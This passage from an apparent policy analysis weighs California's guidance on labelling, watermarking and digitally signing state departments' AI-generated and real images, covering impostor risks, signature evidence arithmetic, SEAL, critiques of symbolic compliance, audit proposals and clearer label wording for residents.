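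The objection is right about impostors, but honest labelling also protects trust in the department. The CDC experiment supports this, since late disclosure damaged trust more than early disclosure did. When a fake appears, residents have to trust the department enough to believe that it did not issue the order.

There is only poor evidence that routine labels would get the public used to checking where pictures come from. Participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues relied on the labels instead of examining the claims more carefully. A link from each official picture to a checking tool might build that habit, but a label alone probably won't.

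State purchasing could have more effect on outsiders. If departments bought only generators with durable marks, some vendors might add those marks for all their customers, including people who later make fakes. Investigators were able to identify the fake pictures of Senator McConnell and of Trump on a golf course from the generators' watermarks. However, the state's leverage is limited. The AI Transparency Act already requires hidden marks from publicly accessible generators, so purchasing rules would mainly affect private tools and the quality of the marks. An impostor can also choose a generator that doesn't comply. In the survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 31 of the 50 generators added no detectable hidden mark.

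### Should the state sign its real photographs too?

Departments could also digitally sign all their official pictures, including real photographs. This addresses impersonation more directly, because an impostor can copy a state seal but can't produce a valid signature without the state's private key. A journalist who received the picture of the breached dam could check for the signature before reporting the evacuation.

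A valid signature would confirm where a picture came from, but not that it was accurate. A department could mistakenly or deliberately sign a photograph of last year's flood labeled with this year's date, and the signature would still be valid.

A missing signature is useful evidence that a picture is fake only if nearly all genuine pictures still have their signatures when people see them. Suppose 1,000 genuine state pictures and 10 fakes circulate on social media. If 60% of the genuine pictures keep their signatures, 400 genuine pictures and 10 fakes have none, so an unsigned picture has only about a 2% chance of being fake. If 99% keep them, 10 of each are unsigned and the chance rises to 50%. Platforms have often removed provenance records, so a missing signature will remain weak evidence until platforms reliably keep these records. A valid signature is useful even before then, because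 it can confirm that one picture is genuine even when many others have lost their signatures.

Some psychological research supports marking authentic pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content, partly because a review of 67 papers found that people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label. In earlier research on fact-checks, adding a "verified" label removed the extra trust that unlabelled items had gained.

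Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants confused the reliability of a provenance record with that of the picture. A label such as "Published by the state fire agency" would therefore be better than "Verified", which people could take as a guarantee that the picture is accurate.

Fritz also reported weaknesses in Content Credentials. Signing certificates can be expensive, and the standard let a signature remain valid even if the certificate had expired or the issuer had revoked it, which would be a serious problem if someone stole a state key. He described an alternative called SEAL, which publishes the keys for checking signatures through the internet's domain name system. California could use SEAL to tie its signatures to web addresses the state already controls, but this would help residents only if their checking tools supported it.

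Item 5 does not call for any of this, but CDT could use the same guidance to recommend signatures for all official images, since departments would need much of the same software to preserve records on their AI-generated ones.

### Is watermarking a token measure without standards and audits?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking without enforceable standards risks becoming "symbolic compliance". They object that laws such as California's set no measurable threshold for how durable a watermark must be. They argue that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark while revealing too little for outsiders to test it. The company also has little reason to build a stronger watermark if competitors offer unmarked images. The researchers propose common technical tests, independent audits and legal enforcement.

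Their criticism applies well to item 5, because Newsom set no minimum standard and required no audits or reports. CDT could issue the guidance and departments could link to it without making the images residents see any more informative.

State departments have different incentives from AI companies because they have no competitors offering unmarked notices. They can also check whether their own published files still contain the marks. The AI Transparency Act lets government lawyers seek penalties from companies that omit marks, but without a measurable standard, they will find it harder to prove that a mark is too weak.

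CDT could answer much of the criticism without waiting for national standards. Fritz suggests compressing, blurring, resizing and cropping marked images, then measuring how often the detector still finds the mark and how often it falsely reports one. CDT could run those tests on the generators departments use, check a random sample of images on state websites each year, and publish both results.

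### Do AI labels describe the wrong thing?

Other critics think even better watermarks would not give people the information they need. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just what changed technically. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that a source label gives people a category but no evidence about the item itself.

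The best example for this view is an old flood photograph that a department posts as today's conditions. It could send drivers the wrong way but needs no AI label, while an accurate AI-made drawing of how to turn off a gas valve does. Labels can also mislead people about content made without AI. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns and Elections, describes a study by a political consultants' foundation, which found that AI disclaimers made viewers more sceptical of campaign advertisements even when the advertisements contained no AI-generated content. The consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but the result is consistent with the independent experiments on true claims.

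A label based on harm would suit a platform that judges strangers' posts, but it makes little sense for a department's own pictures. A department that thinks its picture will mislead people should replace it, and one that doesn't think so won't add a warning. Staff can usually establish how a picture was made, however, without judging their own honesty.

The transport department can still label the picture in a way that helps residents. "AI illustration, not a photograph of this road" corrects the mistake a driver is most likely to make. Adding "Road closure confirmed by the transport department at 9 a.m." makes it clear that the closure is real even though the picture is AI-generated. Researchers could test the two sentences against a plain "AI-generated" label on real state notices, measuring both whether people recognise the illustration and whether they avoid the road.
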